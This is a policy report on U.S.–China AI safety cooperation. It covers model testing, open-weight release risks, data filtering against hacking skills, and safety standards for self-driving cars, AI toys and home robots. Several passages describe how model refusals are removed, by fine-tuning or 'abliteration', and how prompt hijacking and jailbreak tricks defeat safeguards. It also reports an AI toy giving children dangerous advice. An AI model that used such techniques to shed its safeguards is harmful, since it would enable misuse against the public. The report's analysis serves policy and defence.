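CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It was called the AI Safety Institute until the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. It works with American developers, who can supply unfiltered versions of their closed models, and it evaluates foreign models under Trump's AI Action Plan.

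American developers mostly set their own thresholds. In the framework OpenAI published in April 2025, for example, a model reaches the "High" level if it would give people with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI promised to have sufficient safeguards before releasing such a model. In May 2026, the Trump administration was considering a compulsory government review before release, according to *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander 2026).

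China already requires developers to register and test many of their models, but its early rules mainly covered what AI tells the public. Under technical requirements from 2024, companies had to keep a list of at least 500 questions that a model should not answer and check that it refused at least 95% of them. Most of the risks listed with the requirements concerned political content, discrimination, unfair business practices and privacy, so a chatbot could pass even if it was very good at breaking into computers.

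Other Chinese bodies test for more. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute with close government ties, published an evaluation of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT rated one model "controllable risk", its safest category, three low risk and nine medium risk, leaving two that did worse. CAICT has kept most of its test results anonymous, so a foreign government can learn that some Chinese models are risky but often not which ones.

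In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a framework closer to the American ones. It has "yellow lines", at which a developer should tighten its controls, and "red lines", at which it should stop. Developers are not legally required to follow it.

### What testers could tell each other

In his November speech in New York, Bessent said the exchange of testing practices would also cover ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. He did not say which practices the two sides would describe or who would attend.

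In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) had already written in July that binding, enforceable agreements were probably out of reach and that the most important decisions would be domestic. He therefore favoured "AI safety in parallel". He thought such talks could still help each side learn to build safer models and see what the other was doing, so that its leaders would not assume the worst and race even harder.

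Each country could learn from the other. American researchers have more experience of testing for dangerous capabilities, while Chinese regulators have run a national system of registration and testing for four years. Some safety techniques also make models more capable, but if a technique made them 25% safer and only 2% more capable, Sheehan thought Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it.

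Sheehan did not expect either side to trust the other. If Chinese officials said they took a danger seriously, the Americans could ask detailed questions and would often find out whether anybody had thought about it. He also wanted Washington to walk away if Beijing offered safety measures only in return for chips, because he doubted that a half-hearted concession would make any model safer.

Bucknall and colleagues' warning that evaluations can help a rival or expose secrets suggests roughly this division:

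| Material | Exchange it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers that each side tests for | Yes | Developers already publish much of this |
| Thresholds, and what happens when a model crosses one | Yes | They show how cautious a developer is without helping anyone build a model |
| Design of a test, such as the number of attempts | In outline | Some details would show how to get more out of a model |
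| Results | In summary | A grade reveals much less than a full record |
| Questions about weapons or unrepaired software flaws | No | They could help an attacker, and developers could train models on them |
| Prompts and training methods that raise performance | No | They could make a rival's models better |

The two countries could check whether their tests agree without revealing the questions. CAISI and CAICT could each run its own secret biology test on the same ten open models, then compare rankings. If the rankings roughly matched, U.S. officials could put some trust in Chinese results. If a model ranked second on one list and ninth on the other, at least one of the tests would need work.

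American officials gain less than Chinese ones from such exchanges because they can already download and test Chinese models, while Chinese officials cannot do the same with closed American models. Summaries of CAISI's results on those closed models would be one of the more valuable things Washington could offer, with little downside.

Parallel safety works less well for open weights. If a Chinese developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, Americans are exposed to its risks however carefully American companies behave. Sheehan conceded that his approach might prove insufficient, and it is probably weakest here.

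### Why nobody can recall an open model

A closed model usually has two kinds of protection. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and runs separate filters on its servers to check what users ask and what the model answers. Someone who downloads a model's weights gets a model trained to refuse them, but can run it without the filters.

Removing the refusals isn't difficult either. A user can train the model a little further on examples of obedient answers, or use *abliteration*, which means finding the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing and removing it from the weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, put the cost of stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model, GLM-5.3, at a few thousand dollars. CAISI did not test models altered in these ways, so it described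 its refusal results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. Kimi K3's weights take up only 1.4 terabytes, and people can run them on computers with no internet connection, as Forkast pointed out. If Moonshot later found that the model was dangerous, it could publish a safer version, but nobody would have to switch to it. By contrast, when the Trump administration objected to two of Anthropic's closed models in June, the company could take them off the market.

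A test before an open release therefore has to allow for the better ways people will find to use the same weights. A model that falls just below a threshold in October may cross it by spring. Developers of open models should leave a wide margin from the start, because they can't respond to later test results the way the developer of a closed model can.

### What Moonshot filtered out

Moonshot tried to deal with the problem before release by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. It announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and had published the weights by 5 November, when TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) appeared.

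During training, Moonshot noticed that the model was steadily getting better at exploiting software flaws. According to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company traced this to security material in the general data it used midway through training and in the practice tasks it used later. It removed the material from both and kept ordinary programming tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to run its own code on the target.

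A version trained without the filtering solved 90.5% of these tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The filtering therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, or 9.5 of 57.2 percentage points.

An attacker can make up some of the difference by trying again. The released model failed 19% of the tasks after three attempts. If every attempt on every task had the same chance of success, a single attempt would fail about 57% of the time, since 0.57³ is about 0.19. Five attempts would then solve about 94% of the tasks, more than the unfiltered version solved in three. This calculation overstates the attacker's success, because tasks vary in difficulty and the model may never solve some of them. But it suggests that the filter makes hacking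 slower and more expensive without preventing much of it.

Filtering training data has limited use against hacking because hacking is largely programming. A model that can find and fix a bug in a large program has most of the skills it needs to exploit one. Filtering may work better in biology, where making a weapon requires specialised facts that a general assistant can do without. In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute trained small models on data without such material. Long attempts to teach it to the models afterwards failed, although the models could still use dangerous information that a user supplied.

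Other developers' open models also reduced the effect of Moonshot's filter. On the same test, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, so an attacker could use that instead. The filter therefore lowered the best score available from a free model by 4.8 points, from 90.5% to 85.7%. Moonshot still deserves credit for publishing a comparison that few developers have made. Both governments could start from that comparison and ask every developer for the same one.

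### How Western governments rate Chinese models

CAISI has published several evaluations of Chinese models, one of them with Britain's institute.

| Model | Evaluated by | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, May 2026 | About eight months behind the best American models |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and at hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier |
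| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | 32% on a test of exploiting software flaws, against 24% for GLM-5.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, September 2026 | The most capable open model at hacking so far |

To combine many tests into one figure, CAISI treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Its formula gives a model of ability θ this chance of solving a task of difficulty δ:

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

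CAISI then converts ability into points on a scale where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro about 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

By DeepSeek's own figures, its model is only about two months behind. The main reason for the difference seems to be the choice of tests. CAISI picked its tests before seeing the results, and two of them were not public, so developers had less chance to prepare for them. Chinese state media also describe a narrow gap, which China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts at around 3%. Descriptions of a narrow gap and a wide one can both be fair, because the gap varies by test. GLM-5.2 trailed Anthropic's Mythos Preview by 1.5 points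 on a well-known set of science questions that every leading model now does well on, and by 36 points on exploiting software flaws.

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards had mixed results. The model refused most openly malicious requests for help with hacking, but it never refused when CAISI asked it to build working exploits as a technical task. It answered sensitive questions about biology more often than American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. It was better than other open models at resisting *hijacking*, in which somebody hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads.

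The gap in hacking then narrowed quickly. By September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 had abilities similar to those of Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic had kept from the public in April. They also found that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64–100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models. But CAISI had already ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models, and Japan's AI safety institute found that it was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

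Beijing has some reason to see these evaluations as part of the competition. When CAISI published its first, on DeepSeek in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear "that American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", according to NIST. The evaluation itself counted how often models repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives. Officials in Beijing would find CAISI's safety warnings easier to take seriously if it published them separately from sales talk and politics.

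### The dispute over openness

On 20 November 2026 the two House committees alleged that criminals were already using Chinese open models. Over several days in late September and early October, an attacker had broken into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee cited public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

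The case shows that such models are useful to criminals, though the attack might have succeeded without one. Attackers have also misused closed American models, including Claude, which Chinese state hackers used in 2025. But Anthropic could close those hackers' accounts, while nobody can cut off a person running a downloaded model. Britain's institute has warned that open models' growing hacking abilities create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

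Chinese developers reply that open models help defenders. Before Zhipu published GLM-5.3, it tested the model on real software with universities and Chinese security companies. They found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, including Android, Windows and macOS, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Moonshot argued that its model could help people check old software that rarely gets a security review. This argument is especially strong for defenders who can't use the best closed models, such as Hugging Face when it was attacked or the Chinese organisations that Anthropic left out of Project Glasswing.

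Another argument for open weights is that they make other countries less dependent on the United States and China. A September 2026 article on the Chinese site Huxiu, introducing a translated American report, noted that the United States controls much of the world's software and infrastructure and can cut off countries it opposes, as it did with some services in Russia. Cheap Chinese models give other countries an alternative, and a government that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever Washington or Beijing decides later.

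China benefits commercially as well. American chip limits pushed its companies towards open models built on "good enough" technology, according to DW. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes how wide use leads to improvements that attract more users. By March 2026 people had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. The House committees see this as a deliberate attempt to make other countries dependent, and quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described it similarly.

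Yet the committees do not want to get rid of open models. They found that American companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best, and the committees' first recommendation is to build an American alternative. Such a model could win back customers, who would not have to worry about Chinese influence. But criminals could download it just as easily, so the US government would face the same question as the Chinese government about what to test, remove or delay.

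### Rules that both countries could adopt

Neither government is likely to ban open weights, so a common rule would have to make releases safer.

| Rule | What it could achieve | Main weakness | How the other country could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Stop a model that crosses an agreed line | Developers may set the line too high or test too gently | Repeat the tests on the published weights |
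| Filter training data | Remove specialised knowledge | Leaves most hacking ability in place | Measure the finished model |
| Delay the weights | Give defenders time to repair software | Attackers still get the model later | Compare two public dates |

Tests are the most flexible of the three, and each country could require them at home without a treaty. Testers of an open model would first have to remove its refusals, as an attacker would, and then measure what it could do. The other country could repeat the test after release. That would be too late to stop the model, but it would expose a developer that had cheated, and others would treat that developer's next release with much more suspicion.

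Delays in releasing weights are already common. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 on its own servers on 16 July and planned to release the weights by the 27th. It left a 12-day gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted a more lasting restriction and let only registered organisations use their most capable hacking models, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* noted.

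Two weeks is long enough for a quick outside test but too short to make much difference to defenders. The American and British evaluators published their results on Kimi K3 four days before its weights were due. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports an estimate by Epoch AI, an American research group, that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. If a new closed model helps defenders find software flaws, and they repair 15% of the remaining ones each month, 38% are left after six months. Waiting another two weeks would reduce that to 35%, and waiting three months instead would reduce it to 23%.

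Moonshot has suggested a standard that both countries could build on. The company said it did not want open weights to push hacking ability beyond what was already available, and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. A common rule could require open-weight models to lag behind closed ones in hacking ability by a similar margin, while leaving developers free to publish models that improve in other ways.

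Beijing would notice that this rule let American companies release their closed models at once, while Chinese companies waited for them and lost customers. Washington could make the rule fairer by applying it to American open models too, including any that the House committees persuade it to support. It could also press American developers to report the flaws their models find in Chinese software, so that Chinese users got some benefit from the wait.

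For biological weapons, an absolute limit makes more sense than a delay, because vaccines and hospitals do not improve in a few months the way software does. Neither country would allow the release of weights that, with refusals removed, gave a novice substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen. Filtering training data could help developers stay below the limit with little effect on ordinary users. Each country could check the other's open models by downloading them. For closed American models, a summary from CAISI would be enough unless someone stole the weights.

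## Safety standards for cars, toys and household devices that use AI

Most of the AI that people buy comes inside an ordinary product, such as a car, a talking toy or a vacuum cleaner. Its failures usually cause crashes, burns or frightening conversations, not large-scale disasters such as epidemics. The comparison of Chinese and American documents from 2024 found that the two countries agreed most about problems of this kind, including unreliable systems. But experts disagree about whether the two governments need to cooperate on them.

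Daniel Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, argued that the two countries do not need to cooperate on the safety of consumer products that use AI. Castro is vice-president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a research institute in Washington. If a self-driving car malfunctions in Shenzhen or San Francisco, he wrote, the damage is local, and each country can handle it through its own regulations and liability rules. He took the same view of biased algorithms and privacy. He would reserve cooperation for dangers to everyone, such as a model that helps someone design a biological weapon. Even for those dangers, he wanted shared research and incident tracking rather than common laws, noting that countries had made their own rules for genetically modified crops and stem-cell research.

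In *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation* (2026), the Chinese law professor Xiao Junyong found that lawmakers in both countries had similar concerns about personal data, discrimination and the protection of children. He called for joint approaches to labelling AI content and protecting minors, and for regular talks on *mutual recognition*, under which a product that passes its tests in one country can be sold in the other without being tested again.

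Castro's argument works well for cars, because hardly any Chinese cars drive on American roads, but it works badly for toys. The American toy industry estimates that China makes nearly 80% of the toys sold in the United States. A talking bear sold there may come from a Chinese factory and run on an American language model. If the bear is unsafe, American regulators can order shops to stop selling it, but they can't easily make the factory fix the bears it makes later.

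The United States can stop dangerous toys at the port without Beijing's help, and the importing country provides most of the protection. Cooperation would mainly make that protection faster and cheaper, by finding faults before goods leave the factory and sparing companies from testing the same thing twice. Castro warned that an AI disaster could lead other countries to impose "duplicative testing requirements" that would slow both the United States and China.

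### From a draft to a certificate

Product standards describe what a product must do and how to test it. Committees at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) write many of them, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical goods. Each country has one member body. China's is a government agency and America's is a private institute, but in both cases company engineers do much of the drafting. An ISO standard passes if at least two-thirds of the countries active on the committee support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. For vehicles, governments vote in a separate United Nations forum.

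ISO and IEC standards are not legally binding until a law adopts them. China labels its compulsory national standards GB and its recommended ones GB/T. It has had a recommended standard for automatic emergency braking since 2021, and a compulsory version takes effect on 1 January 2028, according to SESEC's *First Mandatory Standard for Automotive Driver Assistance Systems in China*. The United States sometimes writes private standards into law, as Congress did for toys in 2008.

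A laboratory tests samples, and somebody certifies that the product complies with safety standards. Under *type approval*, which the European Union uses for cars, an authority must approve each model before anyone can sell it. China also requires approval before sale. American carmakers *self-certify*, meaning they declare their own cars compliant, and the government can investigate and order recalls later.

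Countries can rely on each other's product safety systems to different degrees. They may accept a foreign laboratory's test report but still issue their own certificate. The IEC runs a scheme like this for electrical goods, and both the United States and China take part, so an American certifier can use a Chinese laboratory's report on whether a kettle gives electric shocks. Accepting the foreign certificate takes more trust, and accepting the other country's rules as good enough even where they differ takes still more.

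Both countries also belong to the World Trade Organization, whose Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade limits how they can use product rules. Governments should base their rules on international standards where suitable ones exist, and must not restrict trade more than a legitimate aim requires. They must notify other members of significant new rules that depart from international standards and give them time to comment. The agreement also encourages mutual recognition. But it counts national security as a legitimate aim, and the United States insists that only it can judge its own security. The organisation's appeals body has lacked the judges to hear appeals since December 2019, so a country that loses a case can block the ruling by appealing.

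### The price of testing twice

Suppose a small company wants to sell a talking toy robot in both countries. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Test | Cost in each country |
|---|---|
| Battery and electrical safety | $12,000 |
| Radio signals | $15,000 |
| Small parts and chemicals | $8,000 |
| What the robot says to children | $25,000 |
| Total | $60,000 |

The company also updates the robot's AI four times a year and must repeat the conversation test for each update. These tests add $100,000 in each country, bringing the first-year cost to $160,000 per country, or $320,000 in all. If each government accepted the other's reports, and the paperwork cost $2,000 each time, the company would pay $170,000. It would save $7.50 a robot if it sold 20,000 robots, but only 15 cents if it sold a million, so recognition helps small companies most. More than 60% of the saving comes from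 the update tests, which makers of ordinary toys don't have to pay for.

The second test may catch a fault that the first one missed. If 2% of new toys have a dangerous fault and a laboratory misses one fault in ten, 0.2% of new toys will be dangerous and still pass a single test. With two independent tests, the figure falls to 0.02%. Repeating the initial tests costs $58,000 more than the paperwork, so it is worthwhile only if a missed fault would do more than about $32 million of harm (58,000 ÷ 0.0018). In practice the second test is worth less, because two laboratories that follow the same instructions tend to miss the same faults. Accepting a foreign report makes good sense when a fault would cause only a minor injury, as with some toys, but less sense for products such as cars, where a fault could kill someone.

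### A common rule for self-driving cars

On 24 June 2026 the United States and China both voted for a global safety regulation on automated driving at the UN vehicle forum. The forum adopted it with the support of 12 members, including the European Union and Russia, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The group that wrote the regulation met 35 times in two years, and the United States and China were among its six co-chairs. This was probably the two governments' most detailed joint work on AI safety, since they had not yet begun the AI dialogue that their presidents had agreed on in May.

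New global rules require makers of driverless cars to have an audited safety management system, use credible tests and monitor their cars' performance after sale, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Each car must have a recorder for safety data and drive at least as well as a competent human.

A manufacturer shows all this in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. A robotaxi company might first state that its cars will drive only in Phoenix, in dry weather, on roads with a speed limit of 45 miles an hour. It would then list the hazards, such as a child running out from behind a parked van, and show how the car handled each one in simulations, on a test track and on real roads. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the draft set no numerical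 pass mark and required no particular technology.

A safety test based on the rate of fatal crashes would be hard to use because such crashes are rare. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a self-driving system would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as American drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance, and the developer would have replaced the software many times by then.

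The weakness of a safety case is that the company writes it, so regulators need enough expertise to find its flaws. The FIA, an international motoring federation, said in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that the regulations should count as "the beginning of an evolving regulatory framework" and not as definitive proof that the technology works.

The forum adopted the same technical requirements twice, under different treaties. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explained that countries in a 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals and can use UN Regulation 185. Members of a 1998 agreement write the global regulation into their own laws and may make it stricter. The United States and China belong only to the 1998 agreement. Their vote therefore gave them a common description of a safe self-driving car, but a company that satisfies one government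 still has to satisfy the other.

### How the two countries are applying it

China is putting much of the common rule into law. In January 2026, its delegate told the forum that China's national regulation built on the UN draft and added more detailed provisions, according to the GlobalAutoRegs record of the session. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory safety standard* reports that China has since issued a compulsory standard for Level 3 and 4 automated driving, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions but may ask a person to take over, while a Level 4 car needs no such help within its permitted area.

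Most drivers will sooner notice a different Chinese standard, for Level 2 systems, which steer and brake while the driver keeps watching the road. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. By 2026, 70% of new passenger cars in China had such a system, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles*. Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026) describes the standard's rules for how the car communicates with the driver, what data it records and how manufacturers train users.

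Some drivers had trusted driver assistance systems too much. In March 2025, three people died in eastern China when a Xiaomi car crashed on a motorway seconds after its driver took over from the assistance system. *China proposes national safety standards for level-2 driver assistance systems* (Li Jiaying, 2025) reports that the government wanted to discourage advertising phrases such as "zero takeover" when it published its draft standard that September.

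Sidley predicted that the United States will "almost certainly" not copy the UN regulation into American law, despite voting for it. American vehicle standards have to be objective, so that a manufacturer can tell for certain whether its car passes, whereas a safety case depends on judgement. The vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is instead developing tests of specific driving skills. It hopes to finish them before Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

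The United States does not yet have a national standard for how well a self-driving car must drive. NHTSA can still investigate defects and oversee recalls, while states license vehicles and enforce traffic law. In its strategy of September 2026, the Transportation Department promised to keep up that oversight and to remove rules that assume a human driver (Fischer, *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*, 2026). Congress has been slow to act. A House panel approved a bill on self-driving cars in February, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). A highway bill with national rules for driverless lorries passed a House committee by 62 votes to 2 in May, but had stalled by June.

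The strategy also aims to persuade other countries to accept American self-certification. China probably won't agree, because it would have to let foreign companies certify their own cars while requiring Chinese companies to submit theirs for approval. Full mutual recognition for cars therefore looks remote.

Sharing test situations would be much easier. Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, recently recalled thousands of vehicles after some drove through construction zones at speed, and its cars have repeatedly failed to stop for school buses. Chinese robotaxis also encounter construction zones, so regulators in the two countries could precisely describe a typical case, such as a lane closed by cones with a worker waving a flag, and each could test its own companies' cars on it. An ISO standard published in 2025 already covers how to evaluate such test scenarios, according to China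 Daily. The regulators could then exchange the types of failure they found without naming companies or sharing their software.

### Toys and companions that talk

China makes a great many AI toys, and Chinese company records listed more than 1,500 AI toy businesses by October 2025. Older safety tests look for sharp edges, small parts and poisonous paint, so a toy can pass them all and still give a child dangerous advice.

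In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, published the results of its tests on several AI toys in its annual report, *Trouble in Toyland*. A teddy bear called Kumma, made by FoloToy, told the testers where to find knives and matches, explained how to light a match and discussed sexual topics in detail. Its safeguards weakened as conversations went on. Kumma ran on an OpenAI model, and OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access. FoloToy withdrew the bear from sale but began selling it again within weeks, after what it called a safety review.

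Other tests had similar results. Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews products for families, judged in January 2026 that 27% of the answers it got from AI toys were unsuitable for children. NBC News tested Miiloo, a Chinese-made soft toy, in December 2025. The toy explained how to sharpen a knife and, when asked about Taiwan, called the island an inalienable part of China. These testers chose a few toys and tried hard to provoke bad answers, so the results do not show how often a typical child would hear one.

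A useful test would need many exchanges. Suppose a toy gives one dangerous answer in every 500 exchanges. A tester who tries 100 exchanges has only an 18% chance of finding the problem (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰), and needs about 1,500 for a 95% chance. A child who talks to the toy 50 times a day would hear a dangerous answer about every ten days. Because some safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on, a standard should also specify how long each test conversation must last.

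Both countries have begun to regulate *companion chatbots*, which imitate a friend or partner and may run on a phone or inside a toy. China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. California's law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026.

| | China's draft of December 2025 | California's SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder to take a break | After two hours of continuous use | Every three hours, for users the company knows are minors |
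| Talk of suicide | A person takes over and contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The company must have a procedure, including referral to crisis services |
| Children | A special mode, and a guardian's consent for emotional companionship | Measures to prevent sexually explicit material |
| Politics | Bans content that endangers national security | No political rules |

New York's law on companion chatbots, in force since November 2025, also requires that users be reminded at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person. In January 2026 a California state senator, Steve Padilla, proposed a four-year ban on toys with companion chatbots. Existing federal law covers some problems. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission accused Apitor, a Chinese maker of toy robots, of letting another Chinese company collect children's locations without their parents' consent, and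 Apitor agreed to settle.

The two countries' aims are similar enough that they could share a test for the most harmful answers an AI toy might give, covering weapons, fire, drugs, self-harm and sex. Neither government would have to accept the other's limits on political speech. A laboratory in Guangdong could run the test for both markets, and each government could add its own questions for toys sold at home. The laboratory would need to test the exact AI model the toy uses in each country, since companies often use a Chinese model in China and an American one abroad.

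### Robots in the home

Standards for household robots are more established than those for talking toys. IEC standards for vacuum cleaners and other electrical appliances mostly address the risks of shocks, fires and moving parts. ISO 13482, from 2014, covers robots that help people with daily life, including ones that fetch things or carry a person. UL 3300, from the American safety organisation UL, covers consumer and service robots.

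The usual safety measure for a machine is a button that cuts the power, but a robot that walks on two legs falls over without power. If a 30-kilogram robot has its centre of mass 70 centimetres above the floor, its fall releases about 206 joules, as much as a 10-kilogram sack dropped from 2.1 metres, and could seriously injure a toddler underneath. The robot therefore needs a way to sit or kneel before it switches off. By 2025 an ISO group was drafting a standard for robots that have to keep their balance, but it was meant for factories and warehouses, where employers can keep children and pets away.

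Robots that learn are also harder to test than ordinary appliances such as washing machines, which do the same thing every time. A robot may handle a cup differently after a software update or in an untidy kitchen. Some home robots let a worker take control remotely when the AI gets stuck, so a test should cover what happens if the connection fails while the robot is holding a pan of hot water.

The two countries could work on these problems together without revealing many secrets. For example, engineers writing a good test for falls need to know how hard robots hit the floor, but not how they balance. Chinese companies make many of the world's walking robots and would have most of the data. In return, American laboratories could contribute hospital injury records, which the US government already collects for other consumer products.

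### What followed the toy recalls of 2007

The two countries have dealt with dangerous toys before. In June 2007 the American company RC2 recalled 1.5 million Chinese-made Thomas & Friends wooden trains and accessories because their paint contained lead, which can damage children's brains. In August and September the toy company Mattel recalled about 20 million toys made in China worldwide.

Most of the toys Mattel recalled, about 18 million, contained small, powerful magnets that could come loose. A child who swallowed two could suffer a torn bowel as the magnets pulled together. Many Americans blamed Chinese factories, but in September a Mattel executive, Thomas Debrowski, apologised in Beijing and said that the "vast majority" of the recalled products had a flaw in Mattel's own design. Responsibility for a faulty AI toy could be just as divided, as it was when a toy company's bear ran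 on OpenAI's model.

On 11 September 2007 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission and its Chinese counterpart agreed to stop the use of lead paint on toys for the American market. They also planned regular exchanges and joint work on toys, fireworks, lighters and electrical goods. China suspended the export licences of more than 700 toy factories in Guangdong that autumn. The American commission later opened an office in Beijing, its first abroad, where staff could explain American rules to manufacturers.

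In August 2008, Congress lowered the limit for lead in paint from 600 parts per million to 90 and required independent laboratories to test children's products. Laboratories in China could do the testing if they met international requirements. They checked toys against American rules, so the United States had toys tested near the factories without having to accept Chinese standards.

Recalls then fell sharply. The American commission counted them by fiscal year:

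| Fiscal year | Toy recalls | Recalls for lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 172 | 19 |
| 2011 | 34 | 4 |

The agreement with China does not explain all of the improvement. American law became stricter at the same time, and big retailers demanded more tests because they feared lawsuits. The 2008 figure was also high partly because people had suddenly started looking for unsafe toys. Some manufacturers switched to a different poison. In January 2010 the Associated Press found large amounts of cadmium, another toxic metal, in some Chinese-made children's jewellery.

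The experience supports Castro on one point, since American law probably did more than diplomacy. But the law worked partly because Chinese laboratories and officials helped apply it. For AI toys, the United States could again write a compulsory test first and then approve laboratories in both countries to run it. It would need a stronger regulator than it had recently, because Trump removed three of the commission's five members in May 2025 and only one was left by that autumn.

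### Standards that favour home companies

A safety standard can exclude a competitor. If a country required every self-driving car to have lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers, it would shut out Tesla, which relies on cameras. A rule that the car must detect a child at 50 metres in the dark would let each company choose its own method. The UN regulation does not require any particular technology, which helps trade as well as innovation.

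China tried a more obvious method in 2003, when it announced that wireless devices sold there must use a Chinese security standard called WAPI. Foreign manufacturers would have had to work with selected Chinese companies to get the encryption technology. After American protests, China postponed the requirement in April 2004, and in 2006 ISO's members chose a rival standard. Companies can defeat a protectionist standard, but in this case it took strong political pressure and several years.

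Both countries still treat standards partly as a way to win markets. Cui Dongshu, who heads a Chinese car industry association, told China Daily that having a voice in setting standards was "strategically important" as autonomous driving grew around the world. The US Department of Transportation likewise promises, in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, that its strategy for automated vehicles will "promote U.S. interests abroad". Even without bad intent, these aims give engineers in each country reason to ask who would profit from the other's proposals.

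Distrust between the United States and China now extends to the laboratories that test products. In May 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve most devices that use radio, voted to stop recognising test laboratories controlled by the Chinese government or other foreign adversaries. The FCC estimated that laboratories in China tested about 75% of the electronics bound for the United States. Many of those laboratories have private or Western owners, so the rule did not end testing in China, but it moved the two countries away from mutual recognition.

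### Accidents, hackers and hostile governments

People often use "safe" to mean both that a product won't injure anyone and that a foreign government can't misuse it. Tests can largely settle whether a product will injure someone, but not whether a foreign government could misuse it.

| Question | Can a laboratory answer it? |
|---|---|
| Will the product hurt someone by accident? | Mostly, by trying it in difficult situations |
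| Can a stranger break into it? | Partly, by attacking it and examining the software |
| Would its maker's government use it for spying or sabotage? | No, because the answer depends on future decisions |

Criminals and pranksters endanger users whichever country made the device. In May 2024 hackers took over robot vacuum cleaners from the Chinese company Ecovacs in several American cities and shouted racist insults through one family's machine. In September 2025 researchers disclosed a Bluetooth flaw in walking robots from Unitree, another Chinese company. The flaw could let one hacked robot infect others nearby. Chinese owners were exposed too, so both governments would gain from a test that caught it.

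Testing alone can't settle the third question because most of these products accept updates over the internet. A laboratory can confirm that a product's current software sends no recordings to Beijing, but the manufacturer could later change that software, and Chinese law can require companies to help the intelligence services. China has the same worry about American products. In 2021, the Chinese military barred Tesla cars from its sites because of their cameras.

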